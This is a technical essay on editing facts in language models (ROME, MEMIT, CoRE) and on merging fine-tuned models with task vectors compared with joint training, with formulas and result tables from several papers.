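*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can, for example, make a model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". ROME changes one weight matrix W, which it treats as a lookup table. The input is a vector k that identifies the subject (the key), and the output is a vector v = Wk that carries facts about the subject (the value). An edit requires a key for the subject and a new value.

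The key depends on the text before the subject, because each token's activation depends on earlier tokens. ROME therefore has the model generate N short random texts x_j, puts each one before the subject s, and averages the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N)·Σ k(x_j + s)

It finds the value by gradient descent, as the vector z that minimises

(1/N)·Σ −log P_z(new answer | x_j + prompt) + D(z)

Here P_z is the model's probability when z replaces the output of W at the subject. The penalty D(z) discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". ROME then updates the matrix:

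W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The update makes W′k* equal v* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The model already has a key for the subject in every context, so ROME can measure these keys and average them. It has no value vector for the new fact, so ROME has to search for one. Separate searches could end at different vectors, as they did for optimised steering vectors, and their average might not produce the new answer. The joint search looks for a single vector that works after all N texts.

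The update formula also gives the strength of the edit in any other context. If the subject's key there is k, the update adds (v* − Wk*) multiplied by

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This factor averages exactly 1 over the N texts, but it can be close to zero in a context unlike any of them.

### Edits with and without varied contexts

Meng and colleagues compared ways of choosing the key, using a score that combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and preservation of related facts. The score was 86.1 with no preceding text, 89.2 with 20 short texts and at most 89.3 with more or longer texts.

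In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 5,000 separate edits with each kind of key. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Model | Key | Edited prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Average over preceding texts | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-J | Prompt alone | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Average over preceding texts | 99.0% | 95.8% |
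| GPT-2 XL | Prompt alone | 99.7% | 88.7% |

The averaged key was slightly worse on the exact prompt but better on paraphrases, especially in the smaller model, GPT-2 XL.

An average can still fail in a particular context. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, studied facts for which a single ROME edit ruined the model. The released code used both averaged and unaveraged keys, and divided each update by a product of the two. In GPT-2 XL, this product was typically 9.6 but only 0.04 for the harmful edits, which made those updates far too large. Using the averaged key throughout prevented the damage, but the edits then worked in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J.

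In nearly all these cases, the subject was the first token of the prompt. First tokens have unusual activations in these models, and the key had been averaged only over prompts with text before the subject. If the averaged keys were of normal size, the edit had about 0.4% of its intended strength on these prompts (0.04/9.6). Putting random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100% in both models.

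Random text is also a poor substitute for text related to the fact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested MEMIT in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. MEMIT, ROME's successor from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads an edit over several layers and also averages its keys over preceding texts. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and put a sentence before each edited prompt.

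They also tested their own method, CoRE, which changes MEMIT in two ways. It uses preceding texts that contain the subject, the old answer and the new answer, and it penalises differences between the model's hidden states after different preceding texts. The penalty resembles the one in V-REx, but applies to activations instead of losses.

| Test | MEMIT | CoRE, new texts only | CoRE, texts and penalty |
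|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt alone | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Paraphrased prompt | 73.2% | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| After a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| After the old answer itself | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |

So edits remain fragile, even when the method takes relevant contexts into account. The test was strict, since an edit failed if the old answer appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. If a sentence names the old answer, the model may repeat it without asserting it, so the last row may overstate how often the model returned to the old fact.

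In a variant with a 10-token limit, 92% of MEMIT's edits still worked after random sentences, 87% after sentences containing a word related to the old answer, and 74% when the related sentence came from the user in a chat.

A high success rate across contexts can also come from damaging the model. Another method, EMMET, succeeded in 78% of cases after the old answer, but the model's average score on general tests fell from 50 to 7.

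### Task vectors

Fine-tuning a model on a task changes its weights from θ₀ to θ_t. The difference, τ_t = θ_t − θ₀, is called a task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of adding such vectors to the original weights:

θ₀ + α·(τ₁ + … + τ_T)

Setting α to 1/T averages the T fine-tuned models, and setting it to 1 adds the full changes. Joint training, the equivalent of pooling, means fine-tuning once on the data from all the tasks.

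Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* that averaging and joint training give exactly the same result after one step of gradient descent on the full data. Each task vector is then −η·g_t, where η is the step size and g_t is the gradient of the task's loss. Their average is −η times the average gradient, which is also the step that joint training takes.

From the second step on, each separate model computes its gradient at a different point. After two steps, the average differs from the jointly trained model by approximately

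η²·(mean of H_t·g_t − mean of H_t · mean of g_t)

where H_t is the curvature of the task's loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. The difference vanishes if the losses are linear over the distance travelled, because H_t is then zero. It also vanishes if all tasks have the same curvature.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and the losses on two tasks are 9(θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Training on each task separately gives θ = 1 and θ = −1, which average to 0, where the total loss is 10. Joint training gives θ = 0.8 and a total loss of 3.6, because it accounts for the first task's greater sensitivity to errors in θ.

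In a network with several layers, changes in different layers also multiply. If D₁ and D₂ are the changes to two successive linear layers, the result is

(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁) = W₂W₁ + D₂W₁ + W₂D₁ + D₂D₁

After merging, the last term includes the product of one task's change to the first layer and another task's change to the second, a combination that occurred in neither fine-tuning run. This product is negligible if the changes are small, which is why averaging approximates joint training best when the fine-tuned models stay close to the original.

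The approximation can be useful even when it isn't exact. *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used weighted averages of separately trained models to predict which mixture of training data would work best. The predicted and actual rankings correlated above 0.9 in experiments on models with 8 and 16 billion parameters.

The theory also suggests merging models after little training. On seven image benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models trained for one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. For language models, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that the best amount of training depends strongly on the merging method.

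### Interference

Two task vectors interfere when adding one makes the model worse at the other's task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that task arithmetic requires "weight disentanglement", meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network brought models closer to this condition and improved the merged models.

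Other methods try to repair the conflict afterwards. TIES, for example, keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. Such repairs don't always help. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned models from four families and found that only plain task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and every model in the merge.

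### Merging compared with joint training

In *Altair-Nidhogg* (November 2026), Khan, R and P compared merging with joint training on a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. They trained a general version, then four specialists, each with extra data for one skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. They also trained two models on all the data together. The table shows how much of the specialists' advantage over the general version each method kept, and by how many percentage points general accuracy changed.

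| Method | Specialists' gains kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the specialists | 52% | +1.7 |
| Full sum of the task vectors | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 |
| Joint training (two models) | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

The jointly trained models outperformed the specialists at the specialists' own skills. They beat the averaged model by at least 64 percentage points, while replacing one specialist with a version from another random seed changed the averaged model's result by at most 8 points. But the skill tests used the same kind of synthetic data as the training. On public benchmarks and on support tickets that mixed languages, the averaged and jointly trained models all scored within 2.6 points of the general version.

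The four task vectors had an average cosine of 0.45, but this doesn't show that the skills have much in common. Khan and colleagues measured each vector from the same general model, and the vectors were about as long as the difference between models trained with two random seeds. If all five models differed only by independent training noise, the expected cosine would be 0.5, because every vector would include the general model's noise. Cosines between refusal directions that share a set of harmless prompts have the same problem.

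McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a much smaller difference. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on easy tasks, medium tasks, or both in AppWorld, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks in simulated apps. The model trained on both completed 16.1% of the 168 test tasks, while two merges of the easy-task and medium-task models completed 14.3% and 15.5%. None of these differences was significant.

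The test could easily have missed a real difference, because 63 of the tasks were too hard for nearly every model. With partial credit, the joint model scored 0.54, significantly higher than the merged models' 0.45 and 0.46. The two specialists averaged 0.45, so merging seems to have averaged their abilities. McClendon cautions against reading much into the partial-credit result, because each model was trained only once.

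Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, describe a case where averaging fails for a clearer reason. They trained one model to answer briefly and another to reason at length, and wanted a merged model that could do either on request. But the merged models gave answers of similar length regardless of the length requested. Joint training kept the two modes separate because the model saw examples of both and could learn to follow the request.

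Kim and colleagues then combined the two procedures. They trained each model mostly on its own task but partly on the others, and then merged the models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this combined method scored 37.5 on average across maths, coding and instruction following, compared with 34.1 for merging models trained on one task each and 33.4 for joint training on an even mixture. The combined method used proportions tuned on a larger model, while the other two used equal proportions, so the tuning may explain part of the difference.

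### Which lessons apply to activation directions

ROME's failures suggest that the choice of contexts matters more than their number. Adding more random texts barely helped, but adding texts about the subject and the old answer did help. Similarly, a few contexts that are likely to change how the model represents a concept may be more useful for finding its direction than many ordinary ones.

Joint fine-tuning has no exact formula like the one for the pooled difference in means, except at the first step. Balanced data can remove a misleading correlation, but the jointly trained weights will still generally differ from the average of separately trained weights.

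Interference also works differently for concept directions and task vectors. Directions added at the same layer sum exactly there, and their effects can interact only through later computation. Task vectors usually change the weights of many layers at once, so the products of their changes in different layers can cause interference even if the vectors are perpendicular.

If the labels are balanced, the hybrid of Kim and colleagues would add nothing to the difference in means, because averaging directions from several mixtures would only reweight the context directions. It could help with trained probes, whose covariance would then include some of the variation between contexts.
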